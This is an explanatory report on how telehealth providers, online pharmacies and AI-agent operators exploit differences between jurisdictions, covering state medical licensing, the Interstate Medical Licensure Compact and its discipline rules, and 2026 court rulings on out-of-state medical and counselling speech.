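# AI agents and jurisdictional arbitrage in regulated services: lessons from telehealth, online pharmacies and offshore providers

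## How remote providers use differences between jurisdictions

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to be based, licensed or hosted so that more favourable rules apply or nobody can enforce the stricter ones. It matters most for regulated services, which only a licensed or authorised provider may lawfully offer, such as prescribing drugs, running a casino, operating a financial exchange or representing someone in court. Licences stop at borders, but for decades doctors, pharmacies, casinos and trading platforms have used the post, telephone and internet to serve people in one place (the client's jurisdiction) from another whose rules suit them better (the provider's jurisdiction). AI systems can now do some of the same work remotely, and the companies behind them face the same differences in rules.

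### What a licence does

American medicine shows most clearly how licensing works, because each state licenses its own doctors and publishes its process. Applicants must have a medical degree and at least one year of supervised training after it, and must pass a national examination, according to *About Physician Licensure* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the association of the state bodies that license doctors. They must also disclose malpractice judgments and criminal convictions.

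After passing the entry test, doctors must renew their licence every year or two, and in nearly all states they must show that they have kept up their education. Patients, hospitals and other boards can complain about them, and the board can then restrict, suspend or revoke the licence, as FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* explains. A licence also identifies the doctor, so an injured patient knows whom to sue. These later functions are harder to apply to software than the entry test is. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) points out that a language model can pass a medical examination, but nobody can hold it accountable for a clinical decision.

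A doctor in Oregon who treats a patient in Alaska by video usually needs to be licensed in Alaska. Under FSMB's *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022), a model policy for state boards, medicine happens where the patient is at the time, and the doctor needs a licence or other authorisation there. This puts the regulator closest to the possible harm in charge. Under Alaska's official guidance, doctors generally need an Alaska licence even to treat their own patients who are on holiday there. The guidance is reproduced in *Professional Requirements*, a survey of state law by the Center for Connected Health Policy.

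States make different exceptions to their licensing rules for out-of-state doctors. Oregon lets them keep treating established patients who are visiting for work, study or a holiday. Alaska allows follow-up care if the doctor has already examined the patient in person. Alabama waives its licence requirement for doctors who treat Alabama patients on fewer than ten days a year, or who treat fewer than ten such patients. Federal law overrides these state rules for doctors employed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, who may treat veterans in any state with a licence from one state. Other doctors with a national practice need many licences, although licensure compacts (agreements that several states enact as law) make the extra ones easier to get.

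Gambling and financial regulators generally also claim authority over business done with people on their territory, wherever the provider's office or server is. Regulation of legal services is even more fragmented. Nannini and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the limits on unlicensed legal practice vary across all 51 US jurisdictions, from a non-prosecution policy in Colorado to regulatory sandboxes in Utah and Arizona, which suspend specific rules for a specific company for a limited time.

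### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state has wide power to regulate a distant provider but can have almost no power to make it obey. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes the standard legal terms for this distinction from the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct; jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law through courts and tribunals; and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

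According to the same summary, excerpted in an open casebook on the H2O platform, a state may make law for conduct elsewhere that has a "substantial effect within its territory". An offshore casino that takes bets from thousands of residents plainly has such an effect, so establishing the right to regulate it is usually easier than enforcing the law. Enforcement requires a person or assets inside the territory, a foreign court willing to honour the judgment, or a foreign government willing to extradite the person.

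In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow told governments that their legal concepts could not apply online because "there is no matter here" (quoted in Pollman 2019, *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*). A French court tested the idea a few years later. Yahoo, an American company, ran an auction site where French users could find Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbade. Yahoo argued that it could not hide the goods from French users without removing them for everyone, but the judge ordered it to block French users anyway. Yahoo had assets in France that could be seized if it refused, as *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr 2007) recounts, and it gave in and took the goods off the site.

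The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith concluded from the ruling that large sites with a presence in many countries have to comply with local law, while small sites with no such presence need not worry much. That conclusion still holds up well, and it implies that a provider can ignore a rule at little risk if it keeps nothing valuable where the rule applies.

### Three forms of jurisdictional arbitrage

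Scholars of finance and tax law first developed the idea of regulatory arbitrage. Pollman collects their definitions, including Victor Fleischer's, which describes a party exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Fleischer's example is a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, which changes the law that applies but not the business. Pollman also cites Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses differences between places, and categorical arbitrage, which uses differences between legal labels within one place. Providers often combine the two, for instance by moving abroad and calling a prescription service a "wellness platform".

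Jurisdictional arbitrage covers conduct of very different legal standing. Some of it is a lawful choice among rules. Before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. Critics disliked the change, but companies may generally choose which office handles which work.

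Other providers use gaps in the rules. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct that sits unclearly between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) turn it into a three-part test: the conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose, and pays better than compliance. Hypothetically, a company could use Alabama's exception for doctors with fewer than ten patients by rotating forty out-of-state doctors and giving each of them nine Alabama patients a year. Each doctor would arguably stay within the exception, and the company would have 360 patients in a state where none of its doctors held a licence. Yew and colleagues describe a similar manoeuvre for AI, in which a firm adds a human reviewer to a system so that it no longer counts as autonomous, whether or not the reviewer makes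 anything safer.

Other providers simply break the law from abroad and rely on nobody pursuing them, as when an offshore pharmacy posts prescription drugs to people without prescriptions. The business decision and the regulator's problem are much the same as when a provider uses a gap in the law, though some writers would not call this arbitrage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "regulatory arbitrage" more narrowly, for firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. The line between a gap and a breach is not fixed either, since a provider will describe its model as a gap, the regulator will describe it as a breach, and a court may take years to decide who was right.

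The standard remedy for jurisdictional arbitrage is to make the rules the same everywhere, but neither this nor the alternatives proposed will remove the differences soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost sovereignty, less room for experiment and slow negotiation among the drawbacks of uniform rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, with like-minded countries perhaps forming clubs. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax, and proposes mutual recognition of safety standards instead of a single global regulator.

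It may be more useful to ask, as Pollman does, why there is not more arbitrage, given how many differences exist between jurisdictions. Part of the answer is that a company cannot choose one law separately from the rest of the jurisdiction. A company that moves to an island for its gambling law also gets the island's banks, courts, workforce and reputation with investors. If it still needs American card payments or an American app store, it has not fully escaped American rules.

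### The means of enforcement

Regulators facing a remote provider keep reaching for the same few tools.

- Action against the provider's licence is the cheapest. It works on people who have a licence and want to keep it, and does little to anyone who never had one. Alaska has stretched the tool by giving its medical board power to sanction out-of-state doctors who treat Alaskans and to recover the costs from them.
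- A civil judgment travels well inside the United States, where the Constitution obliges each state to honour the judgments of another state's courts if those courts had jurisdiction. No such duty binds foreign countries, and their courts often refuse judgments that clash with local policy. Some US states have also passed shield laws, by which the provider's state refuses to help another state punish or sue the provider.
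- Criminal charges frighten individuals more than fines frighten companies, but the state has to get hold of the accused. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Between US states, the constitutional duty covers fugitives, and a doctor who never set foot in the prosecuting state has not fled from it.
- Pressure on intermediaries goes around the provider. An intermediary is a business that the provider depends on and the regulator can reach, such as a bank, card network, search engine, domain registrar, app store or parcel carrier.
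- Geoblocking means refusing service to users who appear, usually from their internet address, to be in a given place. Users can disguise their location. Goldsmith's reply is that no border control is perfect, and that it need not be perfect to have the desired effect.
- Cooperation between regulators covers shared disciplinary records, joint investigations and help with evidence. State medical boards, for example, check a common FSMB data bank before they license anyone.

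### A prescription in four places

AI adds more parties to these arrangements. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as browsing, paying and filling in forms, with little human direction. The core of the idea, according to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, is that the user sets the goal and the system works out the means. The developer trains the underlying model. The operator builds and offers the service that runs on it, and may be a different company in a different country. Reed and colleagues call roughly this party the "deployer", while the EU's AI Act confusingly calls the developer the "provider". An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing involvement.

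Suppose a woman in Alaska with a urinary infection opens an app. An AI agent questions her, chooses an antibiotic, issues a prescription, charges her card and orders the tablets. The operator is a Delaware corporation, and the model runs on rented servers in Iceland. The pharmacy posts the tablets from a fourth place, perhaps Nevada or another country. The textbook *Internet Law* (2004) already described online firms that put parts of their business in different jurisdictions to save costs or escape a ban.

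The patient is in Alaska, so under the usual rule the care takes place there. A human doctor who signs the prescription needs an Alaska licence, because the exception for follow-up care requires an earlier in-person examination. The operator would probably have to join Alaska's register of telemedicine businesses, which CCHP describes. The pharmacy needs a licence in its home jurisdiction, and US states commonly require out-of-state pharmacies to register before they ship to residents. The developer and the owner of the Icelandic servers normally need no medical licence. If no doctor signs, the agent has done a doctor's work but cannot hold a doctor's licence, since it has no degree or residency. Alaska would most likely treat the operator as having practised medicine without a licence.

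If she had wanted a controlled drug, such as a stimulant, the prescriber would also need a registration with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. That registration requires a state licence and does not authorize prescribing outside the state that issued the licence.

If the antibiotic harms her, she can sue the operator in Alaska, because a company that takes payment from Alaskans and has parcels sent to them has deliberately done business there. Delaware must honour the judgment, but the company may not have the money to pay it. A claim against the developer is harder. Liability for a tool that fails depends largely on what the defendant could have foreseen and what precautions it took, and Reed and colleagues observe that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while the firms further along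 know the use but may never hear about the failures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the result the many-hands problem. Each defendant can plausibly blame the next. If the pharmacy is abroad, a judgment against it may be worth very little.

The people worth suing over a service may not be the people able to stop it. If a doctor signs the prescriptions, the board can act against that doctor's licence, but the operator may then hire another doctor. If no doctor signs, the board has no licence to act against. Blocking the servers in Iceland achieves little, since the operator can rent others the same week. Card networks can cut off payment, app stores can remove the app and carriers can refuse the parcels, and most of these businesses have offices or assets in the United States. The model's developer could be the most able to stop the service if the operator reaches the model through the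 developer's own servers, because the developer can then close the account. This option does not exist with an open-weight model. Alaska can also reach the patient, but acting against her would harm the person the licence was supposed to protect.

Real cases are more complicated than this one, but the same four questions apply to each: which difference between jurisdictions the provider exploited, whom the authorities could reach (the provider, its staff or an intermediary), what the authorities tried, and what happened afterwards. The last question is the easiest to skip, because announcements of fines and convictions seldom record whether clients were still getting the service a year later, either from the same provider under a new name or from a competitor further away.

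## Licensure compacts for doctors, nurses and psychologists

A doctor may go without a licence in a patient's state because getting one takes months of paperwork. Licensure compacts are meant to remove that obstacle. Each member state keeps its own licensing law but makes it easier for professionals whom another member has already checked to practise there. Supporters hope that providers will comply if doing so is easy, which would leave regulators with fewer people to pursue.

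The National Council of State Boards of Nursing set up the first of these compacts, for nurses, in 1999. By April 2024 there were 15 in health care, according to *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* (2025). The doctors' compact speeds up applications for extra licences. The nurses' compact makes a single licence valid in every member state, and the psychologists' compact, PSYPACT, authorises them to practise remotely.

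### From one licence to five

In April 2017, a Wisconsin doctor who wanted to work in Colorado received the first licence under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, according to the American Medical Association's Kevin O'Reilly in *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?* The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission (IMLCC), made up of member boards' representatives, runs the system but issues no licence of its own, so a doctor who wants to work in four more states holds five ordinary licences. The agreement's text, IMLCC's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (2015), keeps the usual rule that medicine is practised where the patient is.

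The doctor starts by naming a state of principal licence. This must be a member state where the doctor already holds a full licence and also lives, does at least 25% of their work or has an employer. (A doctor who meets none of these conditions can use the state where they live for federal tax purposes.)

The board of that state then checks that the doctor meets nine requirements. The doctor needs a recognised medical degree, a pass in each part of the national examination within three attempts, completed specialist training, specialty certification and a full licence in a member state. The doctor must also have no criminal record, no past discipline against any medical licence, no action against a controlled-drug registration and no current investigation. These requirements are stricter than those for an ordinary licence, which do not include specialty certification. They all concern a person's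 education and record, so a compact for AI systems would need different ones.

If the doctor passes, the board sends the commission a letter of qualification, which is valid for a year. The doctor then picks states and pays, and the board in each of those states must issue a licence without rechecking the diploma and examination results. Boards apparently make few mistakes at the first stage. They have later found 88 of 132,693 applications for letters to be invalid, according to IMLCC's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026), a presentation to California's osteopathic board.

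Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to treat patients in Texas, Florida, Illinois and Georgia, the four states that issue the most licences through the compact. The prices come from the commission's fee list, IMLCC's *Application Cost*.

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Letter of qualification | $700 |
| Texas licence | $843 |
| Florida licence | $355 |
| Illinois licence | $500 |
| Georgia licence | $500 |
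| **Total** | **$2,898** |

Ohio's board receives $300 of the $700 and the commission keeps the rest, under IMLCC's *Rule on Fees* (2025). Requesting a license in a fifth state later costs another $100 plus that state's fee. Each renewal costs $25 plus the state's own charge, which is $355 in Florida, according to the Florida Board of Medicine (2025). The doctor must also meet every state's continuing education requirements.

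State boards set their own licence fees and receive them in full, so the compact saves paperwork and time but doesn't reduce those fees. It may not save much time on the first licence. The letter takes 38 days on average and the licences another 22, about 60 days in all. Maine's ordinary route took about 63 days in 2025, according to Hunt's *2025 Annual Licensing Report* (2026) to the state's medical board. The compact saves more time on each further state's licence. Maine now issues a compact licence instantly once it has the letter, and North Carolina, which started in January 2026, takes less than ten days on average, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC's impact on NC* (2026).

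The compact has grown quickly and now includes 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. Their boards have issued more than 220,000 licences through it to about 65,000 doctors, with the monthly number rising from three in the first month to 3,633 in March 2026. The average wait for the letter was 36 days in the commission's 2019 study and 52 days in 2022, then fell to 37 days in 2025, even though the yearly sample of completed applications had tripled, as IMLCC (2025) reported.

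### One licence for nurses, remote authority for psychologists

Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, a nurse gets one multistate licence from the state where she lives and can then work in any other member state, in person or remotely, without applying again. She must follow the practice law of the state where the patient is. That state can withdraw her right to practise there, but only her home state can act against the licence itself. Forty states were full members of the compact in January 2026, according to the staffing firm HealthTrust Jobs.

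PSYPACT also lets psychologists licensed in one member state treat patients in the others by telehealth without a licence there. Psychologists apply to the compact's commission for this authority, and the patient's state can limit or revoke it within its borders. The home state keeps control of the licence.

The medical compact leaves each state the most control, because every state where a doctor works issues its own licence, collects its own fee and can revoke that licence. Under the nursing and psychology compacts, a state accepts practitioners it has never licensed. This is quicker for the practitioners, but the state depends more on how carefully other states vet them.

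Even the medical compact limits its members' freedom. They have to license any doctor who presents a valid letter, and the commission's rules have the force of state law. Members can also come into conflict with each other. In August 2025 the commission met to consider whether Maryland was in default of its obligations, then postponed the decision, according to IMLCC's *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025). Changing a compact is also slow, because every member legislature has to pass the same text. When the nursing boards replaced their original compact with a revised one, all 25 member states had to legislate again.

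### How discipline follows a doctor

A doctor in trouble in one state has a reason to keep practising in another, and each extra licence adds a state where they can. The medical compact therefore links a doctor's licences so that discipline against one can affect the others, and discipline against the principal licence has the strongest effect.

If Ohio suspends or revokes the licence of the doctor in the example, the licences in Texas, Florida, Illinois and Georgia automatically take the same status. If Ohio later reinstates its licence, each of the other boards still has to reinstate its own. If Texas suspends the doctor instead, the other four licences, including Ohio's, are suspended for 90 days while those boards investigate. A lighter penalty in Texas, such as a reprimand, does not suspend the other licences. The other boards can treat the Texas findings as settled and impose their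 own penalty, or do nothing.

The boards learn of each other's cases through a shared database. Under IMLCC's *Rule on Coordinated Information System, Joint Investigations and Disciplinary Actions* (2023), they must report public complaints and public disciplinary actions within ten business days, and suspensions and revocations within five. A board must share material from an investigation file when another member asks for it. Boards can also investigate together, and a subpoena from one is then enforceable in the other participating states. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* points out that plain reciprocity, in which a state accepts another state's licence, has no built-in way to pass on later discipline.

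A large exception, in the commission's rules since November 2022, lets any board cancel an automatic suspension immediately if its own state's law allows. Florida could in principle cancel its suspension of a doctor suspended in Ohio on the day it took effect. The commission added the rule five months after the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision let states ban abortion. Its presentation to the California board describes growing concern among states since then about protecting their own doctors, and reports that no board has disciplined a doctor for conduct that another state's medical law governs.

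It is hard to tell how well all this works. By the end of July 2026, boards had disciplined 175 of the 65,558 doctors in the system, in 346 actions. The number of disciplined doctors had roughly doubled from 87 thirteen months earlier, while the number of doctors in the system grew far more slowly. The low overall rate is to be expected, since doctors needed a clean record to join.

There are about two disciplinary actions for each disciplined doctor. Doctors obtain four licences per application on average, on top of the principal one, so there should be around five actions per doctor if every penalty had spread to every licence. But most doctors obtain only one or two extra licences, and minor penalties do not spread automatically, so the ratio fits a system that works well about as easily as one in which discipline often does not reach a doctor's licences in other states. The commission's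 totals do not show how often a board cancelled a suspension or chose to do nothing. Member boards have evidently found the rules hard to apply. They sent the commission's staff questions about discipline and convictions, and the commission's rules committee voted unanimously to review the disciplinary rules, according to IMLCC's *Rules Committee Meeting Summary* (2025).

### What happened when states waived the rules

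Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, almost every state temporarily let out-of-state doctors treat its residents without a local licence. This was a much bigger change than any compact, and it gave researchers a rare chance to study how patients and doctors behave without that barrier.

*Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) examined claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In the first half of 2021, 5% of patients who used telemedicine had at least one visit with a clinician in another state. Most of these visits (57%) were by people living within 15 miles of a state border, and in about 63% of them the patient had already seen the same clinician in person. The highest rate was in the District of Columbia, where 38.5% of telemedicine visits were out of state, nearly all with clinicians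 in Maryland or Virginia.

This does not look like doctors seeking out lax jurisdictions, but Medicare claims would miss cash-only online clinics, which have more reason to do so. Mental health care followed a different pattern. After the waivers, out-of-state telehealth rose by 0.84 percentage points as a share of all mental health visits, from a calculated base of about 0.05%, and new patients drove the increase (*Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers with out-of-state tele-mental health care*).

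Home addresses also understate how often care crosses a border, because patients travel. Shah, Mehrotra and Bressman (2025), in *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address*, checked where one health system's patients were when they connected. They found that 10% of visits were out of state by home address and 19% by internet address. The health system is located where three states meet, so the national figure is probably lower. Doctors are supposed to verify the patient's location at each visit, but Shah and colleagues note that this is "rarely enforced".

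Most of the waivers have since expired. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* describes how some patients now drive across a state line and park to see their own doctor by video. The doctor can legally treat them there, though the care is the same as it would have been at home.

### Effects on access and quality

The best evidence on the medical compact itself comes from Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons (2023), *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*. They followed 145,012 doctors who each had a single practice location in 2014, and compared later growth in locations between doctors whose states joined the compact and those whose states did not. Joining led to about 3% more practice locations. Doctors in member states each added 0.03 to 0.05 more out-of-state locations, or roughly one more for every 20 to 33 doctors.

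That is a real but small effect, and it came almost entirely from states that joined in 2017 and 2018. Some of the growth was in states outside the compact, perhaps because doctors who have set up billing in two states find it fairly easy to add a third. The data end in 2020 and count places of work, so they provide little evidence about telehealth. Deyo and colleagues advise readers to rely only on the direction and significance of the results.

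The commission makes much stronger claims. In its annual report, it says that joining the compact is twice as effective against doctor shortages as all other legislative efforts combined. In its presentation to the California board, it attributes a similar claim to Deyo and colleagues, who compared only participating states with the others and found that practice growth was nearly twice as high in the participating states. The annual report also gives the share of doctors who intend to serve rural or underserved areas as 20% on one page and 54% on another.

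Licence counts are a poor measure of access. Maine had 2,919 more active medical licences at the start of 2026 than at the start of 2018, but only 319 of the additional licences belonged to doctors with a Maine address. Some of the other doctors surely treat Maine patients by video. Others may hold the licence because an employer wanted it, and may never treat any.

There is even less evidence on quality. Deyo and colleagues counted practice locations and Mehrotra and colleagues counted visits, but neither study measured patient outcomes.

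### Objections to the medical compact

The usual complaint about the compact is cost. *Impact of state telehealth policies on telehealth use*, a study of cancer patients, says that the compact does nothing about the expense of keeping many licences and that fewer than 0.5% of clinicians used it. The usage figure is out of date, since the compact's 65,558 doctors are about 7% of the more than 900,000 in the country, but the expense is still a problem. One licence from each of the 41 jurisdictions on the commission's list would cost a doctor just under $17,000 in state fees, before renewals. A national telehealth company can spread that over thousands of patients, but a family doctor would pay $1,543 to keep treating one patient who has moved to Texas.

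Some critics would drop the extra licences. The Show-Me Institute's *Making Health Care Better Through Licensure Reform* argues that Missouri should accept any doctor in good standing elsewhere. Several states have done something like this, and NBER's *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* associates the change with more people having a personal doctor and fewer skipping care because of cost. Defenders reply that compacts cut duplicate paperwork while keeping state authority over safety, as the Nashua Telegraph opinion piece *Healthcare shouldn't stop at state lines* (2026) puts it. Discipline is probably a better argument for compacts, because a state that recognises every licence still needs some way to learn when another state revokes one.

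A compact also cannot bind states that stay out. Six of the states that IMLCC listed as outside in 2025 still are: California, Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, South Carolina and Virginia. Alaska joined in June 2026 but was not yet issuing licences through the compact in late October, according to the staffing firm CompHealth (2026). Even when it does, a doctor licensed only in Oregon will have to apply to Alaska the ordinary way. Members may not pass information from the shared files to non-member boards, so California's regulators have to rely on public records and the national data bank. Partly for these reasons, some groups want Congress to act. The telehealth lobby group ATA Action and Johns Hopkins started a coalition for federal legislation in September 2026, according to *ATA Action Launches Cross-State Care Coalition* (Pennic, 2026).

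### Whether cheap compliance reduces arbitrage

Compacts plausibly reduce jurisdictional arbitrage by one kind of provider, the doctor with a clean record who skipped the licence only because it was too much trouble to get. Even for these doctors, nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. The commission counts licences, but the relevant number is how many unlicensed visits those licences replaced. Regulators rarely check where patients are, so some doctors have probably been treating travelling patients without the right licence for years at no cost, and even a cheap licence would be an added expense for them.

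The compact does less to address differences in what state laws allow. A Texas licence binds the doctor to Texas law, so it doesn't help a doctor who wants to prescribe what Texas forbids. That doctor is better off without the licence, because the Texas board could punish them by revoking it.

For doctors who do join, the linked licences may matter more than the low cost. A doctor with one licence who breaks another state's rules risks trouble in that state, while a doctor with five linked licences risks a 90-day suspension in all five, which could end a telehealth career. Like any action against a licence, this threat has much less effect on the company that employs the doctor.

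Doctors cannot count on the courts to exempt them from state licensing. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that New Jersey may require out-of-state specialists to hold a New Jersey licence before they treat people there by telemedicine, according to News From The States' *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth* (2026).

The compact might also create a little arbitrage. The principal state has the most influence over a doctor's other licences, and doctors can change it whenever another state meets the conditions. A doctor who expected trouble could move to a state with a more lenient board, or a company could put its office in one, since an employer's location is enough to qualify. The uniform entry tests limit the gain, and a suspension by any other member state would still take effect for 90 days unless boards cancelled it. In 2025 the commission adopted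 a definition of "twenty-five percent of the practice of medicine", which makes that one route to a convenient principal state harder to abuse.

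## Court rulings on licensing advice given from another state

Shannon MacDonald, a cancer specialist in Boston, treated an 18-month-old boy for a rare brain tumour. Later, while the family lived in New York, a scan looked odd and MacDonald advised them remotely. The boy is now a teenager in New Jersey and has a scan every year in case the cancer comes back. His family would like to be able to call MacDonald again, but New Jersey counts such a call as practising medicine there, and she has no New Jersey licence.

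MacDonald would only talk on the call, not operate or prescribe. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, so a distant adviser can challenge a licence rule on free-speech grounds that a distant pharmacy cannot use. In 2026 one federal court accepted a counsellor's challenge on these grounds, and another rejected MacDonald's.

### How courts test a limit on speech

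The result often depends on which of three tests the court applies. Under one of them, strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible, and few laws pass. Courts normally apply this test to "content-based" laws, which restrict speech based on what the speaker says.

Intermediate scrutiny is easier for a law to pass. The law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts mostly use this test for "content-neutral" laws, such as a limit on loudspeakers in a park. The easiest test, rational-basis review, requires only a reasonable connection between the law and a legitimate aim. It applies to most regulation of conduct, and nearly every law passes it.

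States used to argue that professional advice was part of a professional's conduct, so laws restricting it had to pass only the easiest constitutional test. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made that argument very hard to defend. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, which tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices held, eight to one, that her talk therapy, which involved no drugs or physical methods, was speech, and that Colorado could not turn it into conduct by calling it treatment. They also repeated their 2018 ruling that "professional speech" is not a separate category with weaker protection.

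Colorado's law was especially vulnerable because it favoured one viewpoint. A counsellor could support a teenager's gender transition but could not help a teenager who wanted to avoid one. Licensing laws do not usually favour a viewpoint, and the majority distinguished them from Colorado's law because they traditionally concern a person's qualifications. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result, added that a law limiting medical speech without favouring a viewpoint might deserve a less strict test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought Colorado was regulating a medical treatment and restricted speech only incidentally.

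After *Chiles*, states had to defend licence requirements as limits on speech, at least for people whose services consist only of talking. The ruling did not strike down any of those requirements.

### Why MacDonald lost

MacDonald sued New Jersey with Paul Gardner, a Pittsburgh neurosurgeon, and some of their patients. Their lawyers accepted that New Jersey may license treatment but argued that a follow-up call is only speech (Caruso, 2026, *Does the Constitution protect a cancer patient's right to call his doctor?*). Doctors who ignore the licensing rule risk criminal charges, fines and losing their licence at home.

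In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, Judge Thomas Hardiman (2026) of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, accepted much of the doctors' argument. He agreed that their advice was speech and that requiring a licence for it regulated speech. He also found the rule content-based, because a doctor breaks it by conveying specific content, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. New Jersey argued that medicine is mostly conduct, so the rule affected speech only incidentally. Hardiman replied that a law's effect on speech is incidental in this sense when the speech is bound up with unlawful conduct, and these doctors planned none.

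That would normally have led to strict scrutiny, which the rule might well have failed, but it survived because of the long history of medical licensing. Under Supreme Court precedent, a long tradition of restricting a certain kind of speech can justify a less demanding test, and in 2024 the Court used that reasoning to uphold a content-based rule about names in trademarks. Hardiman traced medical licensing back to 1518, when Henry VIII let the Royal College of Physicians license doctors in London and prosecute the rest. Physicians then left manual work to surgeons and apothecaries and mostly observed, talked and prescribed, so even this early scheme restricted speech.

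New York and New Jersey had medical licensing laws before American independence, and nearly every state had one by the 1830s. But many of these laws only stopped unlicensed doctors from suing patients who had not paid, and the doctors got round them by asking for payment first. States rarely enforced the tougher laws that provided for fines or prison. Most states repealed their licensing laws during the Jacksonian era, when many Americans distrusted professional privilege and medicine often did more harm than good. States began to bring licensing back in 1859, and by 1898 every state required a licence.

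The early laws failed because losing the right to sue penalizes only providers who need the state's courts to get paid. The operator of an online clinic or chatbot could ignore such a law just as easily by charging a customer's card before the first question.

Hardiman conceded that people in the founding period passed these laws widely and seldom enforced them, which leaves it unclear what they thought the First Amendment allowed. He relied mainly on the later tradition, which spans more than a century. A sceptic could object that a practice most states abandoned and revived decades later is weak evidence of what the Constitution meant in 1791. The other part of his argument is stronger. Licensed doctors remain free to disagree with each other, and unlicensed people can still debate medicine publicly but cannot diagnose or advise an individual patient.

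The court did not decide which of the two more lenient tests applied, because the rule passed the stricter of them, intermediate scrutiny. The doctors accepted that New Jersey had an important interest in patients' safety and did not dispute its standards, but they objected to having to prove their qualifications twice. By their own account, a New Jersey licence costs $550 and takes about three months, or $700 and "weeks" for a doctor who can use the licensure compact. Hardiman found these burdens too slight to matter. In this respect the compact helps states keep their licence rules, because a cheap and quick licence is easier to defend in court.

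The opinion mainly considers the burden that licensing places on the doctor. A family with a worrying scan might not consider a three-month wait a slight delay, though a specialist who expects such calls could apply for the licence in advance.

### The claim about interstate trade

The doctors also relied on the "dormant" Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not obstruct that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Even a law that treats all businesses alike can fail if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

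The court found no discrimination, because every doctor with a patient in New Jersey needs the same licence. It said the rule disadvantages doctors who practise in many states, wherever they are based. This argument is not entirely convincing, since a doctor based in New Jersey already has the licence New Jersey requires. But a rule that applies to everyone on the same terms is hard to challenge as discriminatory.

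The court also found that the burden was not excessive. In 2015 it had let Pennsylvania make some lawyers from other states take its bar exam, and a few forms and a fee are much less trouble than an exam. MacDonald and Gardner pointed out that New Jersey had relaxed its rules during the pandemic, allegedly without harming anyone. Hardiman replied that even if this was true, a few extra weeks and a few hundred dollars did not substantially burden the national market. The court also rejected a claim that New Jersey discriminated against out-of-state residents. It dismissed the father's claim about his right to direct his son's care because only one scan had ever needed MacDonald's attention, so any future injury was too speculative.

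The plaintiffs had until the end of November to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, or longer if they obtained an extension or first asked the Third Circuit to rehear the case.

### One counsellor, two results

Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor in Virginia with a doctorate and more than 20 years of practice, moved her work entirely to video and telephone during the pandemic. According to the Institute for Justice (2024), the libertarian law firm that represents her, one of her clients had moved to New York, and people in Washington, D.C. were also asking for her help. Both jurisdictions required her to get a licence. She challenged the requirements in court, losing in New York and winning in D.C.

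New York won in the Second Circuit in *Brokamp v. James* (2023), three years before *Chiles*. The court assumed that Brokamp's counselling was pure speech but still classed the licence rule as content-neutral, because it applied to talk with a therapeutic purpose whether the client wanted to discuss work, illness or favourite films. The rule passed intermediate scrutiny because it protected mental health and had a limited definition with exemptions. The Supreme Court declined to hear Brokamp's appeal in March 2024.

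The Third Circuit distinguished New Jersey's rule, which is based on the message, from a rule based on the purpose of a conversation, but it did not say that New York's case was wrong. In practice the difference looks small, since an official usually has to know what a counsellor said to work out why she said it. But the Second Circuit has already applied the distinction to legal advice, ruling in *Upsolve v. James* in September 2025 that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice was content-neutral too. Upsolve wanted trained non-lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. A trial judge then ruled for the state in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit*, 2026). The Supreme Court turned down Upsolve's petition on 30 March, one day before it decided *Chiles* (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech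 Suit*, 2026).

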